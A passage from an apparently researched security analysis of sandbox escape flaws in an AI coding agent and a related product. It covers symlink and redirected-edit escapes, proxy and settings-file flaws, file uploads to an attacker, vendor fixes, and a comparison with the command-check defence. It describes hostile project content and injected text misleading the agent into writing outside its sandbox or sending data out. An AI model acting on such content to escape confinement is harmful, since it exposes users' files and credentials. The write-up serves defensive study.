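The links and the redirected edit fit this description exactly, since macOS or Linux blocked the outside write and Claude Code then carried it out. The host-name flaw also fits, since the operating system confined the command to the proxy, which then opened a connection that the command could not have opened itself. The worktree flaw fits if the confined side includes the cloned project, whose contents affected what git did outside Seatbelt.

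The settings-file flaw is only partly a confused-deputy problem. Claude Code was the deputy, because it ran the new hook the next time it started. But the sandbox should have kept the hook out of the settings file, and the limits that Claude Code gave Bubblewrap were incomplete. The empty-list flaw is an exception, because the network limit was missing and so no outside program had to be misled.

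Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July, in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, that several leading coding agents had the same weakness, which was that a program outside the sandbox read what the agent inside it had produced.

Some such programs are unavoidable. Something has to forward the approved network requests, and something has to apply the edits the user wants. What a vendor can reduce is the number of places where an outside program relies on a path, a name or a file that confined code can change. Anthropic's release notes for autumn 2026 contain several changes of this type:

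- Since 30 October, a setting called `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories` has made the file tools refuse any path outside the working directories, in every permission mode. It would probably not have stopped the redirected edit by itself, because the path looked correct when Claude Code checked it.
- Since 6 November, with the sandbox on, Claude Code has loaded skills (packaged instructions for the agent) from a subfolder only if the user starts Claude Code there or deliberately moves there.
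- Since 9 November, Claude Code on Windows has ignored relative and network locations when it looks for programs that it starts itself, such as git. Otherwise, a project could supply its own program under that name.

Another change from 9 November loosens the checks instead. In auto and bypass modes, mods that Claude writes now turn on without asking the user, even if an organisation's administrators have forbidden commands outside the sandbox. A mod's tool calls also no longer trigger a permission prompt, although deny rules and organisation policies still apply. If injected text led Claude to write a mod, the user would have one fewer chance to notice.

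### Anthropic's account of its own failures

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic traced several of its failures to the points where one level of trust meets another. Three reports received between mid-2025 and January 2026 described flaws that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by waiting for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections as they would treat requests from the internet.

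According to Anthropic's release notes, since 30 October the `/ultrareview` command has checked whether the user trusts the workspace before it runs git, and since 6 November folders added to a session have needed their own approval before registering plugin sources.

The other failure was Claude Cowork's upload of a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic had treated its list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations, and now recommends treating each entry as permission to use everything the domain offers. The redesigned proxy rejects foreign API keys and blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other.

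Anthropic concluded in its article that "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". The six sandbox flaws support this, since none of the notices attributes a flaw to Seatbelt or Bubblewrap themselves. The article discusses the failure of Cowork's proxy but omits the host-name flaw in Claude Code's proxy, which Anthropic had fixed two months earlier. It also advises developers to resolve symbolic links before they validate a path. This is sound advice, but the edit flaw reported in July showed that it isn't enough if the path can change after validation.

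Cowork's redesign raises the same issue. The whole agent used to run inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop and local MCP servers outside and left only code execution inside. It says the effect on security was minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that this code can reach. That is reasonable, but Claude Code divides the work similarly, and links and redirected edits allowed escapes across that division. Cowork's programs outside the virtual machine need the same care with whatever they accept from inside it.

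Stronger isolation also kept companies' security software, which normally watches programs on employees' computers, from monitoring activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### Comparison with the command check

The sandbox had six published flaws, one of them without a CVE number, compared with twelve in the command check.

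Attacks on the sandbox usually had stricter conditions than attacks on the command checks. A typical command-check flaw needed a stranger's text in the context window and one command that the check misjudged. The settings-file and links flaws both needed hostile code already running in the sandbox, followed by a restart for the first and a suitable write by Claude Code for the second. The user also had to have turned the sandbox on. CVSS barely reflects this difference. The settings-file, links and worktree flaws have the same vector as the `find` flaw, even though `find` needed fewer steps.

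Flaws in the sandbox were about as serious as flaws in the command checks. Either kind could let an attacker change files across the user's account, run code with the user's rights or send data out. A sandbox escape leaves most users roughly where they would have been without the sandbox. It can leave people in auto-allow mode worse off, because they had given up most permission prompts and relied on the sandbox's limits instead. The US agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the settings-file or worktree flaws, but it made both assessments within two hours of publication.

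The counts of published flaws don't show which defence is stronger, partly because the two have had different amounts of use. Every Claude Code user has depended on the command check since the product's launch. The sandbox is newer and optional, so fewer people use it, and researchers may have had less reason to look for flaws in it.

Published records also omit some fixes to both defences, and the records vary in scope. One may cover a single misread option, and another may cover a fault that defeats the whole network limit.

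The two defences also face different attacks. A user who runs the sandbox with ordinary approvals has both, so hostile code usually has to get past the command check before it can exploit a flaw in the sandbox. The command check therefore stops some attacks before they reach the sandbox, and the sandbox contains some commands that the check wrongly allows. Neither outcome produces an advisory. A fairer test would run Claude Code on the same hostile projects, first with only the command check on and then with only the sandbox on, and count how many attacks succeeded each time.
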